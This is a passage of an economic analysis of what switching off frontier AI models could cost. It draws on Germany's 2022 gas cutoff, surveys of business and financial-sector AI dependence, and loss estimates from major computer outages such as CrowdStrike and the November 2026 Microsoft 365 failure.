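The lost supply equaled 41% of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced most of it, and Germans used about 20% less gas. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. With an elasticity of zero, a 20% cut in gas would have meant a 20% cut in production. Moll and colleagues calculate that the loss would be 2.7% with an elasticity of just 0.05.

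Output in the industries that use the most energy fell by almost 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the feared cascade did not happen. BASF could not easily make ammonia without gas, so it made much less in Germany and brought it in from its plants abroad. Moll and colleagues think that managers who warned of disaster may have been right about their own production lines but wrong about the economy, because when one firm cannot adapt, its customers often can. Similarly, a bank whose assistant works with only one model may be unable to adapt if that model is shut down, while its customers move to another bank.

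Moll and Schularick also helped to write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on the paper, agreed that the forecast had proved largely right, but he thought the biggest reason was that Germany did not have to adjust alone. Much of the Russian gas had been passing through Germany to other countries, and Germany's exports fell along with its imports. He also pointed out that the simple formula assumes every worker and factory stays busy, which rules out a recession. After past oil shocks, people bought fewer cars, and car workers could not easily move to other jobs. The same criticism applies to the worked examples above.

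The German case is encouraging about the size of the harm but much less so about the politics. The government could have deliberately cut off the gas but chose not to, partly because it feared a collapse that did not come. Moll and colleagues estimate that even if the gas had stopped at the beginning of April, Germany would have ended the winter with its storage about a quarter full. The expected cost deterred the government, which got its estimates largely from companies that stood to lose from a cutoff. Jörg Kukies, an official in the chancellor's office, said nobody could know whether the effect would be 2% or 10% of GDP.

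Companies gave their investors a calmer account. Tarek Hassan, another economist who commented on the paper, found that a month after Brudermüller's warning, BASF was telling investors how it was preparing to replace gas. Its managers said they could halve their gas use without stopping production. If an AI company's customers ever warn that a shutdown would ruin them, it would be sensible to check that claim against their reports to shareholders.

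### How AI differs from gas

Germany had stored gas and time to adjust to a cutoff. Demand for gas is about three times higher in winter than in summer, so a cutoff in spring leaves months to prepare, and Bachmann and colleagues therefore advised starting any embargo early. Nobody can stockpile a language model's answers in the same way, so if a developer stopped a model without notice, its customers would be affected within seconds.

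Norwegian gas burns much like Russian gas, but a new language model may answer the same question differently from the old one, so a bank would have to test it before using it with customers. But a rival developer with enough spare chips can supply the whole world without laying a pipeline. In principle, customers could switch models much faster than Germany could build a gas terminal, though how fast they can switch in practice remains to be established.

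A shutdown of all frontier models would also remove the alternative suppliers, whereas Germany got through the winter largely because other countries, such as Norway, still had gas to sell. After the new imports arrived, Germany's loss was about a fifth of its gas consumption, which falls in the mildest column of the table. A complete shutdown would be more severe than any case in the table.

Prices also helped Germany ration gas, but they might not help the users of an AI system in the same way. Gas became so expensive that people who could do without it used less, which left more for those who could not. The government gave households money based on their past consumption, so they could pay their bills and still save by turning down the heating. If a shutdown only reduced the supply of computing power, prices could ration what remained in the same way. But if an order disables a model for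 everyone, hospitals lose it along with casual users, unless the order makes exceptions.

It is also harder to predict who would suffer from an AI shutdown. Hassan called the gas crisis a fairly simple case because officials already had data on how much gas each industry used. Companies' links to AI models are much less well mapped, and surveys of AI use are incomplete. AI's share of the economy can also change quickly, which matters when substitution is difficult. In the calculations by Moll and colleagues, at an elasticity of 0.05, a 20% cut in an input reduces output by 2.7% if the input's share is 1%, and by 4.5% if its share is 2%. An estimate of the cost of a shutdown could therefore be out of date within a year or two if AI spending is growing fast.

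Governments can lower that cost in advance. The ifo Institute's *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent of Annual Economic Output* (2022) urged Germany to encourage people to save and replace fossil fuels immediately, even if no embargo was coming soon. For AI, that would mean paying for fallbacks while the system still works, so that the elasticity is higher when a shutdown happens. The fallbacks would also be useful in an ordinary outage, so the money would not be wasted if no shutdown came.

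## Surveys of how much work now depends on AI

The cost of a shutdown depends on how much work AI does and how easily something else could do it. Most surveys record only whether a firm uses AI, so they give a rough idea of how much work it does and are less useful for judging how easily it could be replaced.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37%. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function, so a firm whose manager drafted one email with a chatbot can count as a user. Comparing recent figures with older ones is therefore misleading.

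*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on extra questions in the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. Similar forecasts have been accurate before. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and adoption had matched that by the end of June. But 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, so the 32% figure is a poor guide to how much of their work involves it.

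Workers report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the gap arises because a survey of firms counts a company with 50,000 employees once, the same as a corner shop. Some employees probably also use chatbots without their managers knowing, in which case their employers haven't planned for losing access to those tools.

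### Large companies and their earnings

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). This is more than four times the Census Bureau's figure, mostly because the samples are so different. Most American employers are small. McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

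Among respondents from those billion-dollar organisations, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of a task by itself, and "scaling" is the stage after experiments and pilots. Companies that are scaling agents are doing so in only some departments. The highest figure for any one function in any industry was 31%.

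Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. Some 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and also called its effect significant. If AI adds so little to earnings, going back to the old methods should cost most companies little in the long run.

Earnings could understate what organisations would lose if their AI stopped. Suppose every bank saves $7 million a year by replacing its call centre with AI, and competition forces them all to cut their fees by the same amount. None of them earns more, but each would face an extra $7 million a year in costs if the AI stopped. Cost savings are therefore relevant too. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had reduced that function's costs over the past year, but only 3% said it had cut them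 by 20% or more.

Tinkoff and colleagues also give some evidence on whether organisations are losing the ability to work without AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only about half that share now report that it did. Most organisations have therefore not cut staff because of AI, and many probably still employ people who remember how to do the work without it. This may change, since 39% expect cuts in the coming year.

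Another result suggests a form of dependence whose effects would appear more slowly. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Software built this way would keep running if the tools vanished, but somebody would have to repair and update it, and a company that never hired programmers might struggle to do so after a few months.

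About 20% of respondents said operating costs, such as developers' charges for each piece of text a model processes, had limited their use of AI. Those organisations evidently have some uses that are not worth the price, which they could drop first in a partial shutdown.

### Financial firms

Financial supervisors' surveys are more useful because they ask what AI is allowed to do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published their fourth AI survey in October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. The more detailed answers come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these answers describe the participants, not the whole sector.

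These firms mostly use agents to advise people. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of the 105 firms used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad freedom to act. No more than 9% let agents make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within the next year.

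When an agent that only advises stops working, the work slows down, but the person it advised still has the authority and probably the knowledge to do it. If an agent that starts payments by itself stops, there may be no such person to take over. By this measure, British financial firms could lose their agents without losing control of their main business.

The type of AI in use is changing, however. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, made up 17% of reported uses. In 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The categories and participants differ between the two years, so the true increase may be smaller, but the shift probably exposes more of the industry's work to the withdrawal of a frontier model.

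Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reported that 30% used AI agents, far below the British 80%, and another 25% were testing them. The samples are small and the definitions may differ, so the gap does not prove that Hong Kong is behind. The survey also found that 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems, which is more telling about dependence. An employee can close a chatbot in a browser and keep working, but removing an AI tool from a chain of linked programs may stop the programs that rely on its output.

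In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 42% had no defined "kill switch" for AI models that cross preset limits, and 92% had at least one language model outside their formal controls, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). The software companies SAS and Microsoft, which took part in the research, sell AI products to banks and so have a reason to emphasise such gaps. Still, a bank that does not keep track of its models can hardly know what would happen if one stopped.

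### What would stop in five sectors

General surveys rarely distinguish language models from the specialised software that industries have used for years, so the following table separates them. Its last three columns are estimates based on how these systems usually work, not survey results, and they assume that the AI stops without notice while everything else keeps running.

| Work | Type of AI | Acts or advises | After an hour | After a day | After a month |
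|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments: scoring for fraud | Specialised | Acts: can block a payment | Simple fixed rules take over | More fraud, or more good payments blocked | Criminals learn the rules and losses grow |
| Payments: customer questions and disputes | Language model | Mostly advises staff; sometimes replies directly | Customers queue | Disputes pile up | Banks add staff or connect another model |
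| Logistics: planning routes and stock | Specialised | Acts, but staff can overrule it | Drivers follow the routes they have | Planners reuse old routes; some deliveries are late | Higher costs and some shortages |
| Logistics: forms and messages | Language model | Mostly drafts for staff | Little effect | Paperwork delays some goods | Firms add clerks |
| Cloud: detecting faults and forecasting demand | Specialised | Does both | Servers run; simpler alarms remain | Engineers find faults more slowly | Providers pay for more spare capacity |
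| Cloud: writing and checking code | Language model | Drafts code; some agents change systems | Engineers pause or work by hand | New features slip | Repairs and security fixes fall behind |
| Power grids: forecasting demand, wind and sun | Specialised | Advises | Operators use the last forecast | Older forecasting methods; more plants on standby | Higher fuel bills |
| Power grids: searching manuals and drafting reports | Language model | Advises | Little effect | Little effect | Slower office work |
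| Hospitals: flagging urgent scans | Specialised | Advises | Doctors read scans in the usual order | Some urgent cases wait longer | Delays last until staffing rises |
| Hospitals: drafting notes of visits | Language model | Drafts for a doctor to check | Doctors type their own notes | Clinics run late | Fewer appointments, or more clerical staff |

Fraud scoring is the only job in the table where the first hour without AI is likely to cost much. Conventional control equipment, rather than a language model, balances a power grid's supply and demand from second to second. Losing a forecast makes the grid more expensive to run, but an operator can allow for the uncertainty by keeping more power stations ready.

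The effects of losing a language model mostly build up over days. A hospital can cope with each doctor spending an extra hour typing notes one day, but if this happens every day for a month, patients wait longer for appointments. People would complain, but the harm is much less severe than the phrase "switching off the hospitals" suggests.

Some survey evidence suggests that logistics still has only a limited dependence on AI. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reported that wholesalers use AI less than American businesses overall. But wholesale is only part of the supply chain, and its many small firms could lag while a few large carriers rely heavily on AI.

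A shutdown could harm computer security more than the table implies. In the Hong Kong survey, 90% of the groups were using frontier models for cyber defence or considering it. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reported that, after the US outages of November 2026, Senator Mark Warner said AI was finding software flaws so quickly that companies felt pressure to fix them all at once. If a government switched off every frontier model, criminals could keep searching for flaws with open-weight models while defenders went back to slower tools. A month of that might do more damage than a month of handwritten hospital notes.

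Several failures at once would also be worse than the sum of the table's rows. A bank can ask staff from another department to answer customers, unless that department has lost its AI too. The table does not account for companies giving language models more authority, either. If a logistics firm lets an agent redirect lorries without a dispatcher, and then dismisses the dispatchers, an outage listed as having "little effect" would leave goods stranded.

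### Reliance on a few suppliers

The British survey also found that outside companies provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning the most important ones, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such providers, and that the three largest companies offering models over the internet accounted for 54% of those with model providers.

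The second percentage is more relevant to switching off a single developer's models. If the three leading suppliers had equal shares, withdrawing one would interrupt 18% of the reported relationships, and most firms could turn to the other two. An order covering all three would interrupt more than half and leave customers competing for whatever capacity the smaller suppliers had. Cutting off a large cloud provider could do more damage than either, since firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace.

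These percentages are hard to convert into losses. A relationship might be a pilot project with ten users or a system that handles a million customers. A bank may also buy software from two vendors without knowing that both use the same language model, which would make its suppliers look more varied than they are. The ten firms with the most AI reported 62% of the highly material systems, so for the country as a whole, what those ten could do without AI matters more than the average of all 196 respondents.

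International financial supervisors also have difficulty monitoring dependence on AI. In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 governments, recommended tracking how critical an AI service is, how few companies supply it and how easily a customer could replace it. The FSB (2025) also found that authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked common definitions and enough data. Dependence on outside suppliers was among the hardest things to monitor.

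By August 2026 the FSB's concern was more urgent. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that firms should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. He was warning about cyberattacks, but firms would need much of the same preparation for a deliberate shutdown, since in either case many would lose the same supplier on the same day.

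*FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board's October 2026 guidance for financial firms lists reduced competitiveness and a weaker ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI. An earlier draft, summarised in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, asked firms to manage their reliance on a few AI suppliers and plan for continuing without them.

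### What a measure of dependence would ask

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 customer questions a day and answers all of them with one language model. If the developer withdraws the model without notice, the bank can restore the service in two days because it has a contract with a second developer and has tested the switch. In the meantime, its remaining staff answer 4,000 questions a day, which leaves 12,000 unanswered.

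The second bank would give the same answers in an adoption survey and has the same number of staff, but it needs three weeks to find, connect and test another model. Its staff answer 4,000 questions a day for two weeks by working overtime, then tire and answer 2,500 a day. By the time the new model is ready, 136,500 questions have gone unanswered, more than 11 times as many as at the first bank.

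They differ in how long a replacement takes and how long the fallback can hold out until then. A fallback that can do all the work for a month is enough if the replacement takes three weeks. If it lasts only three days, the bank has a serious problem from the fourth day. A good survey would therefore ask firms:

- Which services would stop or slow down within an hour, a day and a month of losing each AI model, including models inside software bought from others?
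- What would do the work instead, and when did the firm last test it on real work?
- How much of the normal workload could that fallback handle, and for how long?
- How long would it take to put a permanent replacement into service?

The answer to the second question needs a date because an untested fallback may exist only on paper. The British survey comes closest to covering this. According to Lewis Silkin, only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier. Legal 500 reported that 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for highly material systems from outside companies. A contract might bring the second bank some compensation, but the 136,500 questions would still go unanswered.

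The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported that the FCA now expects firms to test their AI systems under stress, keep fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model. The FCA also plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses. If it publishes the results, they could show which services stopped and for how long, whereas managers answering a survey can only guess.

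## What major computer outages have cost

An outage shows how companies cope without a piece of software. Several outages since 2024 have been large enough for insurers and economists to estimate what they cost. None of them was an AI shutdown, which could cost more or less. Some estimates give the economic loss, which is the whole cost of an event, while others give only the insured loss, the part that insurers pay, which is often a tenth of the total or less.

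### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that large organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update. The software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so when it failed, the whole computer crashed, restarted and crashed again. Millions of machines went down within 90 minutes, according to Semafor's *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024). Withdrawing the update did not repair them, and a technician often had to visit each machine and fix it by hand.

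Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, slightly under 1% of all Windows machines. The affected devices included computers at airlines, banks, pharmacies and hospitals. Finansavisen's *8,5 millioner Windows-enheter ble rammet* (2024) reported that Norway's central bank had to hold some of its loan auctions by telephone and email.

Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of the 500 were affected, and those companies lost roughly $43 million on average. TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* gives a rough breakdown by industry. Banks and health care companies together lost about $3 billion, airlines $860 million, and retailers and IT companies about $500 million each. Manufacturers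 lost only tens of millions.

Parametrix expected insurers to pay between $540 million and $1.08 billion, or 10% to 20% of the total. Many of the companies had policies with large deductibles and low limits relative to the potential cost of an outage. Parametrix's chief executive roughly estimated the total loss worldwide at $15 billion.

The losses Delta Air Lines reported to its shareholders in August 2024 provide a check on the airline figure. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel, for a net loss of $500 million. That is 58% of what Parametrix estimated for all the Fortune 500 airlines combined, so the estimate is believable only if the other airlines had comparatively small losses. Part of Delta's lost revenue was refunds and compensation that went to its passengers, so the loss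 to society was smaller than the loss to the company.

### Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia deleted the internet address of a database that many of its other services use. Programs could no longer find the database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that about 70,000 organisations were affected and that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million.

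Nine days later, Microsoft's cloud also failed because of a fault in Azure Front Door, which routes internet traffic to many applications on Microsoft's servers. The outage began at about noon in New York, and at one point Microsoft's status page showed network problems in every region where it has data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Says It’s Recovering From Global Cloud Outage* (2025). Alaska Air was among the companies affected. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reported that the outage lasted more than eight hours but appeared less disruptive than Amazon's.

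### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a package of email, calendar, document and meeting software that many offices depend on. Its users began to lose access to their email at about noon Central Time on Thursday 12 November 2026. Within an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage*. Some American workers went home early, and others used the phone or walked to a colleague's desk. In Australia, courts lost their video feeds and some job seekers missed online interviews.

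Reports differ on how long the Microsoft 365 outage lasted. CyberCube counted about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in all, according to *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026). *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that, according to Microsoft's notice, the outage ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, about 22 hours after the first complaints. It added that chat and online meetings were mostly available throughout the outage, and people could still open files stored directly in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service.

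Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that the Microsoft outage caused about $7 billion in lost productivity. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians* points out that the 430 million people some reports describe as affected is roughly the number of Microsoft 365 users, not a count of those who had trouble. Patrick Anderson, the consultancy's head, thought most users suffered only inconvenience. He calculated that up to 26 million on the Thursday and 51 million on the Friday lost enough working time to matter economically, according to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*. He called the estimate a starting point, since nobody knew the full extent of the outage.

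Kovrr, which models cyber risk, estimated a much higher total of about $16 billion, according to Takvim's *Dünyaya 17 milyar dolarlık dijital fatura! Microsoft çöktü, ABD'de uçuşlar durdu* (2026). Howard reports that CyberCube expected insured losses of less than $100 million, with a cautious upper limit of $350 million, while the rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million and the insurance broker Acrisure $700 million. Kovrr's central estimate of insured losses was also about $700 million, but its scenarios went as high as $1.4 billion.

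Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, later said the outage would reduce the company's revenue by between $200 million and nearly $500 million, according to UA.News' *Outlook outage could cost Microsoft nearly $500 million in revenue*. Much of this is credit that Microsoft owes customers under its contracts. It should not be added to the $7 billion, because a credit moves part of the loss from the customer to Microsoft without increasing the total.

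### The US ground stop, November 2026

On Friday 13 November, while Microsoft was still restoring email, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost reliable radar and radio links at air traffic control centres across the United States. At 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time it ordered aircraft to stay on the ground, and at 8:15 p.m. it let them take off again, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. The ground stop therefore lasted four hours and 21 minutes, although some reports round it up to nearly five hours.

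The published flight counts differ largely because reporters took them at different times. WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the flight-tracking site FlightAware showed about 5,000 cancellations and more than 10,000 delays at 8 p.m. *Why were thousands of US flights grounded?* (Patnaha, 2026) cites a Reuters count of 6,600 cancellations and 8,600 delays. By early Saturday, IBTimes UK had 9,132 cancellations and 7,030 delays. Delays fell as cancellations rose, presumably because airlines cancelled flights they had first delayed. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations, 9,082 of them by major airlines, but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

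Anderson Economic Group estimated that the nationwide ground stop cost passengers more than $1.9 billion (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*). The group counted 20,000 cancellations and 35,000 delays from Friday to Monday and subtracted the number that would be normal for those days. Passengers whose flights were cancelled but who travelled later lost $1.3 billion in time and in spending on hotels, meals and taxis. Those who gave up their trips lost at least $240 million, and those on delayed flights lost $378 million.

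The total leaves out the airlines. Bernstein, a financial research company, estimated that American, Delta, United and Southwest together lost $345 million in profit, which would bring the combined cost to about $2.2 billion. That sum may count some losses twice, because refunds that reduced the airlines' profits also reduced passengers' losses. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the stop had cost the economy "billions of dollars", which is consistent with the estimates, but he was asking for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control at the time, according to Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost ‘Billions of Dollars,’ Duffy Says* (2026).

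### What caused the November outages

Microsoft traced its outage to three problems that would have been harmless separately. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, described them in a post summarised in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). In July, Microsoft had begun installing a software fix on the servers that direct traffic to its office services. The fix had a hidden defect that could freeze a server under heavy load. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, the chat and meeting service, switched to the same servers as email, which added to their load. An unrelated fault the day before had also put nearly 14% of the servers out of action.

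When the first servers froze, automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze as well. *What caused massive Microsoft outage?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the affected servers were unresponsive at the worst point, and that a further fault disabled the safeguards that should have kept the failure within one region. Restarting the servers was not enough, because they froze again as soon as traffic returned.

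The air traffic failure began during work by the contractor L3Harris to replace copper wires with fibre-optic cable at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A faulty router there flooded the FAA's network with connection attempts. Duffy said that engineers usually do such work at night at large sites, but nobody had expected that a small one could bring down the whole system. The FAA's account, which is still preliminary, also names a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, as a possible source, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*.

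More failures followed within days. On 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble making payments, and on 17 November Apple's online services and an internal network at the National Security Agency had problems. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed the pressure to patch AI-discovered flaws all at once, often without time to test the patches. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he compared the surge in flaws to finding 100 leaky pipes in a day instead of one a month.

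Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. Publicly, the NSA said it was doing scheduled routine maintenance, JPMorgan Chase referred to a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update, according to NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* and IANS. Any of these could involve a security patch, but none of the statements mentions AI.

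Some experts doubt that so many failures in one week could be a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that the failures suggested a shared cause, such as a common supplier or update. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a single culprit very unlikely but could not rule it out. Many companies rushing to patch their software at once would explain a cluster of failures without an attacker or a common supplier. The cluster may also have been smaller than it looked. Customers of several banks reported trouble on 16 November, but Bank of America said its own systems had worked normally. Some complaints may have come from people trying to send money to or from Chase.

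Hurried patching does not seem to have caused the two outages with large cost estimates. Warner himself said the ground stop came from physical upgrades. Microsoft had finished installing its faulty fix months before the outage, and said neither a cyberattack nor AI was involved. So the estimated $7 billion and $1.9 billion are the costs of ordinary engineering mistakes, unless the final investigations find otherwise.

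Specialists also disagree about whether the patching problem will last. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Unless that changes, more patches will cause more outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of newly discovered flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their old software.

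### How the estimates work

Parametrix estimated lost income. The basic method is to multiply a company's revenue per hour by the share that depends on the failed system and by the number of hours lost, then add costs such as overtime. The hard part is allowing for sales that customers merely postpone. A shop that normally takes $10,000 an hour and closes for six hours appears to lose $60,000, but if half its customers come back the next day, it loses only $30,000. An airline, by contrast, cannot sell an empty seat after the plane has left.

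Insurance models such as CyberCube's estimate how many of an insurer's customers use the failed service, how long each was without it, and what their policies would pay. Many policies pay nothing for the first eight to 12 hours of an outage, and some do not cover accidental failures at outside suppliers. Policies may also exclude time when staff cannot work, unless the company also loses revenue.

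Suppose an insured company lost $10,000 an hour during the 18 hours of severe disruption at Microsoft, for a total of $180,000. If its policy covered only losses after the first ten hours, $80,000 would qualify. After a $50,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $30,000, or 17% of the total loss. If the outage had lasted eight hours, like the Azure failure in 2025, the company would still have lost $80,000, but the insurer would have paid nothing.

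Scaling up an insured loss is therefore a risky way to estimate an economic loss. In Parametrix's figures for the CrowdStrike outage, the insured loss was 10% to 20% of the economic loss. For Microsoft's outage, the share could be as low as 1.4%, if CyberCube's insured estimate of $100 million and Anderson's economic estimate of $7 billion are both right. Applying that range of ratios to Amazon's outage would give an economic loss between $190 million and $41 billion, which is too wide a range to be useful.

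Anderson and Kovrr both valued lost working time by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours each one lost and the value of an hour. If an hour of work is worth $45, a round figure for the United States, Anderson's $7 billion equals 22 minutes for each of the 430 million users of Microsoft 365, and Kovrr's $16 billion equals 50 minutes. Nobody measured how long the average user was idle, so the $9 billion difference between the totals may come from assumptions that differ by about half an hour per user.

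Even an accurate count of idle hours could overstate the loss. An accountant who cannot open her email on Friday morning may check invoices instead and answer the messages on Monday, so her employer loses very little. But the count could understate the loss if one of those messages was a bid with a Friday deadline.

Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies and put the cost of downtime at $600 billion, about 86 times Anderson's estimate for the Microsoft outage. The survey covers many outages, including ones that never make the news, and counts consequences such as fines. But executives have to estimate these costs from memory, and Splunk, which partnered on the study, sells software for preventing downtime.

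### The outages on one scale

The table below compares the four outages that have loss estimates. Only the loss estimates are published, and the last three columns are calculated from them. The last column assumes that the United States produces $30 trillion a year, or about $82 billion a day.

| Outage | Loss estimate | Loss per person, machine or organisation | Loss per hour | Share of one day's US output |
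|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500; $15 billion worldwide | $1,800 per machine, from the worldwide figure | $45 million over five days, from the Fortune 500 figure | 7%, from the Fortune 500 figure |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | $38 million to $581 million, insured loss only | $540 to $8,300 per organisation | $2.5 million to $39 million over 15 hours | 0.05% to 0.7% |
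| Microsoft 365, 2026 | $7 billion worldwide | $91 per day for each seriously disrupted user | $320 million over 22 hours | 5%, from US losses only |
| US ground stop, 2026 | $1.9 billion, passengers only | About $250 per passenger | $440 million over the stop itself | 2% |

CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reported that Anderson Economic Group put the cost of the recent outages to the United States at more than $6 billion. Subtracting the cost of the ground stop leaves an inferred American share of the Microsoft loss of a little over $4 billion, more than half of the worldwide total. Althoff thought that users in Europe and Asia had the most trouble, but the American loss could still be larger because American wages are high and the outage began in the middle of the American working day.

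The passenger figure is also approximate. The aviation data company Cirium estimated that 11,000 flights due to leave after 4 p.m. on the Friday would have carried 1.5 million people, or about 136 per flight. If the 55,000 flights delayed or cancelled over the four days were similar, about 7.5 million people were booked on them. Some of those flights would have run late anyway, so the ground stop affected fewer people, who probably lost more than $250 each.

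An outage's hourly cost depends heavily on whether recovery time is included. The ground stop cost $440 million an hour counting only the stop itself, but about $20 million an hour over the four days that airlines took to recover. Most of the harm came after the FAA had fixed the problem, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities. The CrowdStrike outage was similar, because withdrawing the update took far less time than repairing the computers.

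The shares of output give only a sense of scale, because these losses are not the same as a fall in GDP. GDP excludes the leisure time that stranded passengers lose and rises when they pay for a hotel. Still, none of the estimates in the table comes close to a full day's output, even though each outage affected thousands of organisations or millions of people. Even if the United States had borne all of the loss, Kovrr's figure of $16 billion would be about a fifth of a day's output.

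*Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's of London and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, considered a cloud failure much longer than any of the Amazon and Microsoft outages. It estimated that if an attack took one of the three largest cloud providers offline in the United States for three to six days, businesses would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion, or between an eighth and a quarter of one day's US output at the time. Insurers would pay between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion of that, about a fifth. This is a much larger share than in the Microsoft outage, partly because a failure of several days lasts well beyond the waiting period in most policies.

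Anderson estimated that the Microsoft outage cost as much in less than a day as the low end of that forecast. The comparison is loose, since *Cloud Down* modelled business losses in one country while Anderson valued working time around the world. But companies now run much more of their work in the cloud than they did in 2018, so a failure of three to six days would probably cost more today than *Cloud Down* forecast.

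## What outage costs say about switching off an AI model

Customers lose an AI model in both an outage and a shutdown, but the two usually differ in ways that change how much the loss costs. A faulty update can cost billions of dollars in a few days, but that does not by itself show that switching off AI for months would cost far more. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube guide for insurers, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum put a model's outage and its revocation in the same category of loss, and their example is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

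| | Recorded outages | Withdrawing one model | Removing all frontier models for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | Anything from none to months | Probably little if the danger is urgent |
| What stops | Computers, networks or office software, and whatever runs on them | Features that use that model | Every service built on a frontier model |
| Substitute | Often none in time | Another model | Smaller models, ordinary software or staff |
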